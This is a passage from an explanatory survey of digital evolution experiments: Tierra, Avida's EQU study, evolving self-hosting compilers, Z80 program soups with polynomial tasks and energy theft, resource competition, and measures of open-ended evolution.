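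Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also simulated the Z80, a real processor, with 16-byte programs on a grid. The first self-replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time. Later ones used instructions that copy a whole block of memory, and these usually replaced the earlier kind. The programs clearly became better at copying, but the team reports no skill unrelated to copying. Programs for the same processor did learn mathematical tasks when Cicala and colleagues rewarded those as well as copying.

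No self-replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. SUBLEQ can carry out any computation, including self-replication, but the shortest self-replicator the team managed to write has 60 bytes. They designed a variant that allows one of 25 bytes, but none appeared there either, even after billions of executions. When the team added a handwritten self-replicator, it often took over quickly in both languages. The obstacle was apparently finding the first one, and the team suspects that its length matters a great deal.

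### Why copying favours short programs

The computer scientist Lance Williams explains in *Evolution of Tail-Call Optimization in a Population of Self-Hosting Compilers* why selection for copying tends to strip programs down, a process he calls degenerate evolution. An efficient self-copying program is easy to write, and the time it takes to copy itself is proportional to its length. Once a program copies efficiently, the main way to make it faster is to shorten it. Code that does anything besides copying adds length, so selection removes it.

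The unrolled loops in Tierra are an exception, since a few extra instructions can speed up the copying of all the others. But the benefit is limited, because each further repeat saves less overhead than the one before and adds just as much code.

To solve this, Williams made reproduction itself a harder task by writing a quine that compiles its own source code. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the basic operations that a machine carries out. The program exists as machine operations but, much like the Python quine, carries its source code as stored text. When it runs, it reconstructs its full source code from the text and compiles it into a new set of machine operations that carries the same text. Mutations change the source code, so the offspring inherit them.

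Many different compilers can be correct, and a longer one can be faster. It can do extra work to produce more efficient operations, which benefits its descendants because its output is the next compiler. The extra work is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes to compile the additional source code.

The improvement that evolved is called tail-call optimization. Normally, when one function calls another, the machine saves its place and returns to it afterwards. If the call is the last thing the first function does, there is nothing to come back for, so saving the place is a waste. Two kinds of mutation together can produce a compiler that checks for this. In the following sketch, `call` stands for the operations that make the call, and `save(call)` for the same operations with saving and restoring added:

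```
original:      save(call)
after bloat:   if last then save(call) else save(call)
after shrink:  if last then call else save(call)
```

The bloat mutation inserts a random test whose two branches are identical, so it changes only the length. The shrink mutation then simplifies one of the branches. Most shrink mutations of this kind break the compiler, but this one makes it faster. The change can occur in two places in the compiler, one for each of two kinds of function call.

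| Compiler | Non-trivial tests | Return operations per self-copy |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 8 | 551 |
| First optimization only | 9 | 333 |
| Second optimization only | 9 | 432 |
| Both | 10 | 183 |

A non-trivial test is sometimes true and sometimes false while the compiler compiles itself, and Williams uses the number of such tests as a measure of complexity. A return operation restores a saved place. The figures are lower bounds for each type, since actual members of the population often had other additions. Compilers with both optimizations evolved in 81 of 100 runs, each with a population of 200 and lasting 100 generations. In about a third of those runs, the two optimizations arose in separate lineages and were joined when the software combined two parents.

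### How much did selection for copying achieve?

Williams's software changed the definition of fitness every ten generations, alternating between favouring the compilers with the most non-trivial tests and favouring those with the fewest return operations. The experiment therefore rewarded complexity directly half the time, so a rise in the number of tests is not surprising in itself.

That reward only partly explains the two additional tests. Extra tests earned nothing during the efficiency phases, and useless ones put a compiler at a disadvantage. These two survived because they saved 368 return operations. New types tended to appear in the complexity phases and take over in the efficiency phases, as one would expect if the complexity phases supplied variants and the efficiency phases selected among them.

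It is unclear whether selection for efficiency alone would have produced the same compiler, because Williams reports no comparison runs without the complexity phases. A bloat mutation makes a compiler slower until the right shrink mutation follows, so selection for efficiency would tend to remove it before then. Useful mutations were also more likely because the random tests consisted of parts found in the compiler's own source code, including those needed to recognize a final call.

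The software also kept broken compilers out of the population. It ran each altered compiler, then ran its offspring, and kept the change only if the offspring and grand-offspring had the same nonzero number of operations. It then combined parents until it had 200 working compilers. In Tierra, by contrast, broken programs occupy memory and use processor time until the reaper deletes them. Williams's compilers never competed directly for memory or time, and the number of return operations stood in for the resources needed to reproduce.

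Even so, the result differs from the shrinking programs because compiling is useful for more than reproduction. A compiler with both optimizations could make other programs faster too, which would be a gain in capability from selection for more efficient reproduction. But Williams tested the evolved compilers only on their own source code. A mutation that broke a feature the compiler never uses on itself would have passed the test, so the evolved compilers may have become worse at compiling other programs.

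## Can selection give programs new abilities?

In Tierra, selection removed most code that did anything besides copying because, as Williams explains, such code makes a program slower to copy. Avida can make the extra code worthwhile by giving programs more processor time when they perform other tasks. Under these conditions, programs have evolved abilities their ancestors lacked, and researchers have traced the evolution of one such ability mutation by mutation.

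### How Avida works

An Avida genome is a loop of instructions, usually drawn from a set of 26. A virtual processor runs them in order, except where an instruction makes it jump. The processor has three registers that each hold one 32-bit number, and two stacks that store more numbers. Programs copy themselves much as they do in Tierra, and random errors replace, insert or delete instructions during this process.

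The programs live on a grid with one program per cell. An offspring usually goes into its parent's cell or a neighbouring one and replaces any program already there. Every program automatically gets a basic share of processor time, which can be proportional to genome length, as in some of Ray's runs. The experimenter can then multiply this share for programs that perform certain tasks.

The tasks are usually logic functions. A program reads 32-bit numbers from its environment, combines them and outputs the result. Avida compares the output with the correct answers and gives no reward if even one bit is wrong. Only one instruction, `nand`, performs logic. It takes two numbers and produces a 0 wherever both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. All other functions require one or more `nand` steps, along with instructions that read, move and output numbers.

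The hardest function, EQU, produces a 1 wherever its two inputs match and needs at least five `nand` steps. Here is one way to compute it, shortened to four bits, with the inputs X = 1100 and Y = 1010:

| Step | Calculation | Result | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X nand Y | 0111 | NAND |
| 2 | X nand step 1 | 1011 | OR_N |
| 3 | Y nand step 1 | 1101 | OR_N |
| 4 | step 2 nand step 3 | 0110 | XOR |
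| 5 | step 4 nand step 4 | 1001 | EQU |

A program that can compute NAND, OR_N or XOR therefore already has part of what it needs for EQU.

### The EQU experiment

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test Darwin's idea that complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. They started 50 populations, each with 3,600 copies of a handwritten program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic function. No single mutation could give it even the simplest one. Thirty-five of the program's 50 instructions were idle. A copy of it had 0.225 mutations on average, and each run lasted about as long as 16,000 generations of the original program.

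The reward for a function doubled with each additional `nand` step it required:

| Function | Produces a 1 where | Fewest `nand` steps | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
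| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs match | 5 | 32 |

A program earns the reward for each function only once in its lifetime, and the rewards multiply. A program that performs all nine functions gets about 34 million times as much processor time as an equally long program that performs none. The programs share a limited amount of processor time, so this advantage shrinks as others acquire the same functions.

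The team then repeated the experiment with some of the rewards removed:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers 36 environments with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no particular simpler function was essential. The difference between 46% and 34% may be due to chance.

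The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they tested more genomes, about 21 million on average compared with 12 million when all functions were rewarded. They tested more because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. But there are about 10<sup>70</sup> possible genomes of the ancestor's length alone, and selection did not favor the parts from which EQU could be built.

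### Harmful mutations on the way to EQU

In one population, Lenski and colleagues reconstructed the full ancestry of the most common program at the end of the run. Its lineage includes 344 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps had small effects, but two cut fitness by more than half.

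One of these two harmful mutations, at step 110, disabled NAND. Only two programs ever had the resulting genome, yet the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. To find out whether this was a coincidence, the team reversed the step 110 mutation in the first program that could perform EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary.

The lineage flourished because the two mutations together quadrupled its processor time. The first halved the time by disabling NAND. The next multiplied it by 32 by adding EQU, but also divided it by 4 by disabling AND.

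A single mutation completed EQU, but the function depended on much older code. Of the program's 60 instructions, 35 were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. In all 23 populations that evolved EQU, the parent of the first program with EQU could already perform at least four simpler functions. In 20 of the 23, the mutation that completed EQU disabled one or more of the parent's functions. Even so, the population with the reconstructed lineage eventually evolved programs that performed all nine functions.

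In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013), Art Covert and colleagues tested whether harmful mutations matter more generally. In some populations, they replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one as it occurred. These populations ended up with lower fitness than populations in which harmful mutations could occur normally. According to Covert, in 50 normal populations over 45,000 generations, only 36 harmful mutations later became part of a beneficial combination, and only 11 of them were necessary for further evolution. The benefit of allowing harmful mutations shrank or disappeared when the team made the mutation rate much higher or lower.

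### How much information does a genome gain?

One can also measure how much information a genome stores about its environment, its physical complexity. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* estimates it by testing which instructions work at each position. The programs in this experiment had 100 instructions of 28 possible kinds. If *N* of the 28 kinds work at a position without a significant loss of fitness, the position holds

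1 − log<sub>28</sub> *N*

instructions' worth of information. A position where only one kind works holds one full unit, or about 4.8 bits. If five kinds work, it holds about half a unit, and if all 28 work, it holds none. Adding up the positions gives a first estimate for the whole genome. To allow for mutations that affect one another, the researchers also tested programs with up to eight mutations at once.

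The estimated information in the dominant program rose from 49.4 to 55.0 units over 203 generations that included a major improvement. This gain of 5.6 units, or about 27 bits, averages 0.13 bits per generation, well below the one-bit limit for a population that doubles and then loses half its members. The gain is uncertain, since other ways of counting in the same study put it between 3.0 and 6.4 units.

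The measure can mislead when several species coexist. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* points out that pooling their sequences lowers the estimate, although a community with more species would seem more complex. It suggests measuring each species separately and adding the results.

A gain in information doesn't by itself show that a program has a new ability, because an instruction needed for copying adds as much information as one needed for EQU. The EQU experiment tested what the programs could do, so it is more direct evidence that capability rose.

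### Which self-replicators can gain new abilities?

Avida experiments typically start with handwritten programs, as *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* notes, so the programmers might have given these ancestors an unusual capacity to evolve. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) tested this by generating a billion random programs at each of three lengths. They found 170 that could copy themselves and produce offspring that could do the same: 6 with 8 instructions, 58 with 15 and 106 with 30. None of those with 15 or 30 instructions copied itself exactly, even without random errors, but their altered offspring could still reproduce.

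Most of the 170 programs more than doubled their fitness in 1,000 generations of selection for copying speed. About 3% did not, and the researchers called these evolutionarily sterile. They then took the 58 programs that were 15 instructions long and rewarded their descendants for performing logic functions. Each program founded ten populations, which evolved for 10,000 generations. All 58 produced a logic function in at least one population, though some were far more reliable than others. The handwritten ancestor did worst, evolving logic functions in only one of its ten populations. This makes it unlikely that programs evolve new abilities in Avida only because of a specially designed ancestor.

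How a program copies itself can also affect which abilities its descendants acquire. In Avida, a read head marks the next instruction to copy, and a write head marks where to put it. A 15-instruction program must set the heads 15 positions apart before it starts copying. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, found two main ways to do this among 75 random self-replicators of fixed length. Jumping programs move the write head into place in one jump. Looping programs run their copying loop about 15 times to move both heads forward, then send the read head back.

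If the copying loop has three instructions, including one copy instruction, a jumping program executes 57 instructions per offspring and a looping program executes 102. The jumping program can also extend its loop more easily. Adding two more copy instructions reduces the number it executes per offspring from 57 to 35.

The table shows how many programs of each type evolved a logic function in at least one of ten populations. In the last column, the populations started with descendants that had evolved for 1,000 generations under selection for copying speed alone.

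| Type | Programs tested | Evolved a logic function | Evolved one after selection for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 62 | 26 | 7 |
| Looping | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Selection for speed made the jumping programs less likely to gain other abilities later. The researchers attribute this to mutations that improved copying but occupied positions that could no longer change without slowing the program. The looping programs gained fewer such improvements, so more of their instructions could change freely until a useful combination appeared.

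This trade-off may depend on how much the genome can grow. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions and found 914 self-replicators, again of two types. This time the genomes could grow, and the looping type improved its fitness more, evolved longer genomes and acquired nearly all the new logic functions.

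In 200 further runs, all 914 programs competed in the same population. Three of the fittest programs founded the winning lineage in about 65% of the runs, and all three were of the type that was better at gaining new abilities. But C G and colleagues warn that the fittest self-replicator could just as well have little capacity to evolve, and its success would then limit what its descendants could become.

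### Can selection improve the capacity to evolve?

Selection acts on how well programs reproduce now, but it can also change how readily their descendants adapt. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) alternated Avida populations between two environments, each of which rewarded functions that the other penalized. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common genome from each population and tested all of the roughly 3.1 million variants with one or two changed instructions.

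When the environment had switched about every 30 generations, a median of about 45,800 variants were perfectly suited to the other environment. The median was about 4,600 when the environment had switched every 300 generations, and one when it had stayed constant. Populations whose environment switched every 30 generations had evolved genomes in which a mutation could easily restore functions they had recently needed.

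This did not help them acquire entirely new tasks. When the researchers moved programs from all the environments into one with 127 new tasks, the programs' history made no clear difference to how many of these they acquired, as long as the mutation rate was fixed.

In another version of the experiment, offspring inherited their parent's mutation rate with small random changes, so the rate could evolve. The rate fell to about 7 errors per million copied instructions in one constant environment, but stayed at about 900 per million in the environment that switched every 30 generations. This time, a population's history affected how many of the 127 tasks it acquired. The original ancestor's descendants acquired a median of 30, while descendants of programs from that switching environment acquired about 42. Descendants of programs from constant environments acquired fewer than the ancestor's did.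 Programs from the first version showed the same differences when given the evolved mutation rates.

The capacity to evolve can therefore evolve, but for new tasks the improvement came from a higher mutation rate, not from a better genome. Selection in a constant environment reduced the capacity to evolve by making copying more accurate. Kumawat and colleagues caution that their environments ruled out generalists by penalizing opposite functions, and that their programs could not sense which environment they were in.

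### Does it matter who sets the rewards?

In all these experiments, people chose the tasks and decided how much processor time each was worth. In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, Ewert, Dembski and Marks argue that much of Avida's success comes from this built-in knowledge. All three support intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains features of life better than natural selection does. They describe the rewards for simpler functions as stair steps towards the harder ones, and report that Avida performs worse without these rewards. They also found that a simple evolutionary search with the same prior knowledge reaches the target with far fewer instructions.

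None of the 50 populations in the EQU experiment that got no rewards for simpler steps succeeded, which confirms that the steps matter. Lenski and colleagues answer the charge that the experiment was rigged by arguing that evolutionary theory itself requires simpler stages to be useful. This is a good answer because the team specified which outputs earned a reward, but not the code that produced them, and different populations found different solutions. But it doesn't explain where the rewards would come from if nobody designed them.

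In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) dropped the extra reward for harder functions. A host program needed a resource to reproduce and could obtain it by performing any of the nine functions. Half of the 100 populations also contained parasites, which could infect a host if they performed a function that the host also performed. An infection took 80% of the host's processor time. All hosts and parasites could at first perform only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

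A host could escape the parasites around it by switching to a function they didn't perform. But individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including ones that hosts had abandoned, so returning to an old function offered little protection. Hosts had to keep finding new functions, which were usually harder. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up with simpler functions than hosts that still had parasites.

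Competition between programs can therefore reward harder tasks even when no experimenter sets that reward directly. The gain in capability was narrow, however, because most hosts performed only one function at a time. Performing several would have exposed them to more parasites. The experimenters also chose the nine functions and the rule that a parasite could infect only hosts that shared a function with it. Cicala and colleagues let copying arise from random code instead of designing it, but they too set the mathematical tasks.

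Rewarding a function doesn't in itself make an experiment unnatural, because natural environments also reward some functions. *The Origins of Specialization* mentions a laboratory population of *E. coli* bacteria that evolved the ability to grow on citrate after more than 30,000 generations. The reward came from chemistry, because the bacteria could use citrate as food.

But citrate feeds a bacterium directly, while a program that computes EQU benefits only because a rule gives it extra processor time for the correct output. In a computer's memory, a task brings no such benefit unless someone writes a rule to reward it or, as with the parasites, other programs make it useful.

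The comparison with nature also doesn't show that a difficult task will have useful intermediate steps, or that those steps will bring large enough rewards for selection to favor them. In the EQU experiment, even the smallest reward doubled a program's processor time. Abilities with smaller rewards would spread more slowly, and chance would eliminate more of them before they became common. Finding suitable intermediate tasks for a harder problem may require much of the knowledge needed to solve it.

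## How do limits on memory, time and energy change what evolves?

In Tierra, competition for memory and processor time mostly made programs shorter, because only copying brought success. The same limits can have other effects when a program also benefits from computing. Two studies from 2026 tested this with programs that started as random bytes. Older experiments in Avida tied each task to a resource that could run out.

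### One memory for copying and computing

Cicala and colleagues started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, the processor that the 2024 soup experiments also used. They divided the programs into 32 task groups, each with its own square grid and one polynomial to evaluate. For example, a program might be given *n* and have to output 2*n*, *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n* or *n*<sup>3</sup>. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs have to multiply by repeated addition.

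Each round goes as follows:

1. Every program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes changes at random.
2. The computer selects a program and a partner for it, usually a neighbour on the grid.
3. The selected program runs alone on three inputs between 0 and 15. If it gets all three right, the pair interacts with a probability of 1, minus a penalty for running time. If not, the probability is 0.3.
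4. In an interaction, the computer joins the two programs end to end, runs the result from the first byte of the selected program, and cuts it in half again.

A program spreads only if its own code overwrites its partner, because the system never copies programs. Solving the task gives a program up to 3.3 times as many chances to do this, but does not protect it when the computer selects a neighbour that can overwrite it.

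Copying and calculating therefore compete for the same 32 bytes, so the first replicators, which were long chains of copying instructions, displaced task solvers as they spread. Compact replicators reversed the task solvers' decline by using the Z80's block-copy instruction, which needs only a few bytes of setup.

Compact replicators have an advantage even without tasks, because they tolerate mutations better. If a replicator needs only four of its 32 bytes for copying, a random mutation hits the copying code one time in eight. When the researchers removed the tasks, the compact type still took over, but more slowly.

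They then disabled block copying, leaving only an instruction that copies one byte at a time. Programs evolved a loop of about 11 bytes around this instruction. With tasks, the loop eventually replaced the long chains. Without tasks, it had not fully replaced them after ten million rounds. This suggests that rewarding calculation favoured copying code that left room for it. But the tasks may not explain the whole difference in speed. In the runs without tasks, every selected program interacted, so fewer mutations built up between copies and robustness mattered less.

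### A price on running time

The penalty for running time applies only to programs that pass the test. If such a program runs for *k* steps, the pair interacts with probability

1 − *Ck*/512,

where 512 is the maximum number of steps and *C* sets the strength of the penalty. At the usual value of 0.3, a solver that never stops on its own interacts 70% of the time, while one that stops after 55 steps interacts 97% of the time. At the highest value tested, 0.7, a solver that never stops does no better than a program that fails the test.

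In 800 runs with different values of the penalty *C*, programs ran for fewer steps when the penalty was higher, but solutions appeared about as often. Most of the reduction in steps came from an instruction that halts the program once the answer is ready. Completing the task in fewer steps counts as a gain in capability, although the calculation itself is no faster.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt only during the test. The test places the input in a part of the processor that always holds zero during an interaction, so a program can check this value and halt if it isn't zero. This works for 15 of the 16 possible inputs.

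Other programs used the same difference to skip copying during the test, when it brings no benefit. One program that computed 2*n* copied itself every time it ran, which took 46 of its 55 steps. A program for the harder task *n*<sup>2</sup> averaged about 26 steps because it skipped the copying, and it did so without a separate set of instructions. During the test, the processor read the two bytes of the block-copy instruction as part of a memory address. During an interaction, a jump landed one byte later, so the processor read the same two bytes as the instruction to copy.

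### Stepping stones between tasks

In the main experiment, 5% of pairings used a partner from the whole population instead of the neighbourhood, so a program that evolved in one task group could spread to another. Cicala and colleagues counted a task as solved when at least a tenth of its group gave the right answer for all 16 inputs. Without this mixing, the groups solved only linear tasks such as 2*n*. At 50% mixing, they solved fewer of the harder tasks than at 5%, presumably because programs from other groups kept overwriting those suited to the local task.

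A larger population did not make up for the missing connections. The researchers gave each task in turn to the entire population, which was 32 times as large as a single group. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Similarly, EQU never evolved in the Avida experiment when it was the only function rewarded.

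To see which tasks served as stepping stones, the researchers recorded the last solved group from which each lineage had received code. These records can mislead, because a lineage can pass through a group without keeping anything useful from it. They therefore tested the most common path directly by giving the whole population one task at a time, in two different orders:

| Order | Sequence of tasks |
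|---|---|
| By apparent difficulty | *n*, *n*<sup>2</sup>, *n*<sup>3</sup>, *n*<sup>3</sup> + *n*, *n*<sup>3</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n*, *n*<sup>3</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n* + 3 |
| From the recorded ancestry | 2*n*, *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n*, 2*n*<sup>2</sup> + *n*, *n*<sup>3</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n*, *n*<sup>3</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n* + 3 |

The order taken from the ancestry worked much better on quadratic and cubic tasks. A formula that looks simpler on paper can take the processor more steps to compute. One evolved program computed *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n* by adding *n* to itself in a loop that ran *n* + 1 times. Another computed *n*<sup>2</sup> by running the same loop and then subtracting *n*.

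Nobody had to know the best order in advance, which partly answers the objection that experimenters build the solution into the rewards. But people chose the 32 polynomials, and many of them are useful steps towards others. If the list had contained only cubic tasks, mixing would have had no easier solutions to spread.

### What does it cost to carry the copying code?

A control experiment tested whether programs gain anything by having to evolve their own copying. Instead of running the joined pair, the system overwrote the partner with an exact copy of the selected program. Mutation and mixing worked as before. Cicala and colleagues ran each version 2,000 times:

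| Tasks | Runs that solved a task, copying evolved | Runs that solved a task, copying built in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | large majority | large majority |
| 10 quadratic | about 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| 4 cubic | 4–7% | 21–31% |

Built-in copying was clearly better for the harder tasks. It left all 32 bytes free for calculation and made every copy exact, but the experiment doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

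When programs had to evolve their own copying, lineages reached the same task from a wider variety of other tasks. This held at different mutation rates, so it wasn't just a result of noisier copying. But the extra variety did not lead to more solutions, so if the only goal is programs that can evaluate polynomials, it is better to provide the copying than to make them evolve it.

Even with copying code on board, 32 bytes can hold a surprisingly difficult calculation. In an extended experiment with 64 task groups, a self-replicating program evolved that computed *n*<sup>6</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n*. It had no room to store separate powers of *n*, so it used the equivalent form

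*n*(1 + *n*(1 + *n*<sup>4</sup>)),

which needs only one running total. It built this up in five rounds of multiplication. To save further space, it used some of its bytes both as instructions and as addresses to jump to. In this case, the shortage of memory favoured a more economical method of calculation, because the task still had to be solved.

### When stealing energy doesn't pay

Programs can also compete for energy, which in these simulations is a number that limits how much a program can run, separate from the energy the real machine uses. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave each of 16,384 random Z80 programs 24 units of energy per round. A program can store up to 255 units, and each instruction it runs uses one. Programs run in pairs, at the same time and in a shared memory, and the one with more energy runs faster. For example, a program with three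 quarters of the pair's energy has a 75% chance of running the next instruction.

The researchers added an instruction that steals energy from the partner. The thief receives only 80% of what the partner loses, and the rest disappears. Suppose that copying takes 11 instructions and that a thief steals 16 units once per round. The table shows the change in a program's energy:

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
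|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gets more energy by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. If energy translated directly into offspring, programs that steal would take over, just as freeloaders drive out helpers in the simple replicator model. In the experiments, however, stealing stayed rare, even when the computer paired programs at random. The programs still overwrote one another, so they were cooperative only in the sense that they didn't waste energy on theft.

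One explanation is that thieves run out of energy before they finish copying. Suppose a program needs *L* steps to copy itself and steals *δ* units at every step, of which it keeps a fraction *α*. Each step then costs the pair 1 + (1 − *α*)*δ* units. If each partner has only the *ε* units it received that round, the pair runs out before the thief has finished whenever

2*ε* < *L*(1 + (1 − *α*)*δ*).

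With 24 units per program, 11 steps and 80% efficiency, the limit is just under 17 units per theft. This fits an experiment without mutation, in which stealing fell sharply when the amount taken per theft rose from 16 to 32 units.

The formula fits a broader test less well. Jha and colleagues combined four levels of efficiency with six amounts per theft, from 4 to 64 units. The formula predicts that thieves starve at five of the six amounts when efficiency is 25%, and at none when it is 95%. Yet thieves made up about a fifth of the population at both levels, and about 30% when each theft took 64 units. The formula leaves out savings, which can keep a pair running long after its new energy is gone, so starvation is at most part of the explanation.

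The researchers suggest that the timing of copying also matters, and they studied this in a much simpler model of 1,000 individuals, each of which either always steals or never does. When two individuals meet, the one with more energy is more likely to replace the other's strategy with its own. When two thieves meet, both lose energy.

If theft happens before the contest over copying, a thief can use the stolen energy to win, so thieves take over even though theft wastes energy. If the contest depends on energy levels from before the theft, the stolen energy doesn't help thieves win, and they die out. They also die out if copying happens before theft, because both partners then have the same strategy and a thief can rob only a copy of itself.

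In another version, individuals inherited the timing along with the strategy. Non-stealers took over when mutual theft lowered the pair's total energy or left it unchanged, and kept a substantial share of the population even when mutual theft increased it. In this model, wasted energy alone does not stop theft, but it can when combined with the right timing.

The result also depends on how the simulation distributes and deducts energy. In one variant, programs with more than 128 units of energy received no free energy, the partner with more energy always ran first, and a new instruction let programs give energy away. When each program spent energy on the instructions it ran, stealing spread through a large part of the population. When each program instead lost energy for any use of its memory, including use by its partner, giving became common. Limited energy can therefore make theft unprofitable,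 but only under some rules.

### Resources that run out

In the EQU experiment, performing a function multiplied a program's processor time by the same factor no matter how many other programs performed it. Avida can also link each function to a resource that programs use up, so each program receives less processor time for a function as more programs perform it.

Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, supplied nine resources, one for each of the nine logic functions. They varied the rate of supply over six orders of magnitude but kept the population at 3,000 programs. All programs descended from one ancestor that could perform none of the functions. The researchers counted groups of closely related programs as species:

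| Supply of resources | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Very low | programs that performed no functions and lived on the basic energy every program receives |
| Intermediate | up to six species that used different mixtures of resources |
| Very high | one fast-growing species that performed only the simplest functions |

At an intermediate supply, a rare species has an advantage because few others use its resource. When researchers reintroduced species in small numbers to test this, each one recovered. In one community, one species used a single resource and another used five. When the supply is very high, an unused resource gives no such advantage, because the resources already in use never run short. When it is very low, a program loses more than it gains by performing a function.

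According to *Natural Niching* (Goings, 2010), species can coexist in this way only if they differ in how well they use the resources and each resource is scarce enough that additional users reduce its value. In a well-mixed environment where species don't interact in other ways, the number of species that persist can't exceed the number of resources.

Diversity doesn't always peak at an intermediate supply of resources. In the model of *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* (2013), specialists dominate when resources are scarce. The study attributes Avida's different result to its basic energy, which lets programs reproduce slowly without using any resource.

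The number of species can be stable while the species themselves change. In *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013), researchers reduced Avida populations to as few as one program and let them recover. In the long run, the populations had as many species as before on average and used the same resources, but their species kept changing. The supply of resources apparently determined which niches were available, but not which programs filled them.

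A more diverse population can perform more functions in total without any individual program becoming more capable. But diversity may also make difficult functions easier to evolve. In *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, Walker (2012) found that the difficult function EQU evolved more often with limited resources than with unlimited ones. It evolved most often at intermediate supplies, including in 171 of 200 populations at one level.

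Part of the reason is that programs often lose simpler functions when they gain EQU. With unlimited resources, a program that loses NOT and NOR in exchange for EQU gains nothing, because NOT and NOR together multiply its processor time by 32 (2 × 16), the same as EQU. With limited resources, many programs may already be competing for the rewards for NOT and NOR, so losing those functions reduces a program's processor time by less. Walker found strong evidence that this smaller loss contributed to the result.

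### When does scarcity make programs more capable?

Jha and colleagues tested how energy limits affect evolution by letting programs earn energy for solving two kinds of task. A program could add a constant to its input, or add its own input to its partner's. It received free energy only when its reserves fell below a set threshold. Programs solved both kinds of task more often when the threshold was low, because they had to earn more of their energy.

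Two programs earned 120 units each if both solved the individual task, and 144 each if both solved the joint task. If one solved the individual task while its partner solved the joint one, it earned 168 and its partner earned 48, so a program could gain by leaving the joint task to its partner. Even so, programs came to favour the joint task when free energy was scarce. Stealing increased for a while as they evolved the necessary code, then declined.

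In preliminary trials, programs with a very low energy supply starved before they could copy themselves, so nothing could evolve. Programs can also respond to scarcity by doing less. Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007) gave Avida programs a slowly diminishing resource, and the programs evolved to sleep when it was scarce, even though they missed opportunities by sleeping.

Scarcity favours new abilities when they bring in more resources than they use and the program still has enough left to copy itself. If only copying brings in resources, selection favours using less for everything else, and programs shrink as they did in Tierra. If there are several resources and each becomes less valuable as more programs use it, the population tends to split into specialists.

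## Does the improvement ever stop?

The programs in these experiments gained abilities during runs of limited length. Longer runs might only have repeated old abilities, or they might have kept producing new ones, which would make the evolution open-ended. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concluded that biological evolution was far more open-ended than any artificial-life model. According to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), most artificial systems still plateau in complexity.

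### Endless novelty is easy

The quine with a built-in counter outputs a different program in every generation, so its novelty never ends. Its complexity also never stops growing, by one definition, if it always eventually exceeds its current level. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* proves that any deterministic program that passes through infinitely many different states meets this definition if complexity is measured by algorithmic information. Yet the quine gains no ability beyond copying itself and counting. Endless gains in capability would require an endless supply of new tasks or continual reductions in the resources needed for old ones.

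Novelty, complexity and fitness also don't always increase together in evolving populations. Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, followed a simulated population for about 20,000 cell generations. Each cell ran an evolving program and earned more resources if it belonged to a medium-sized group. The groups took on ten distinct forms over time. The first specimen of one new form was less fit than the population before it. Another form depended on fewer than 10 instructions for its fitness, down from more than 30, yet one specimen was clearly fitter than its predecessors.

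*The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) compared 262,144 cellular automata and found almost no correlation (−0.002) between self-replication and how visually novel their patterns were, as measured with an AI vision model, so looking new is not evidence of self-replication either.

### Counting what persists

In 1992 Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a way to measure whether evolution keeps producing useful innovations. The simplest version counts the time steps in which each type of organism exists. If three types have existed for 10, 40 and 100 steps, the diversity is 3, the total activity is 150 and the mean activity is 50. A fourth statistic, new activity, covers types that have just lasted long enough to suggest they are well adapted.

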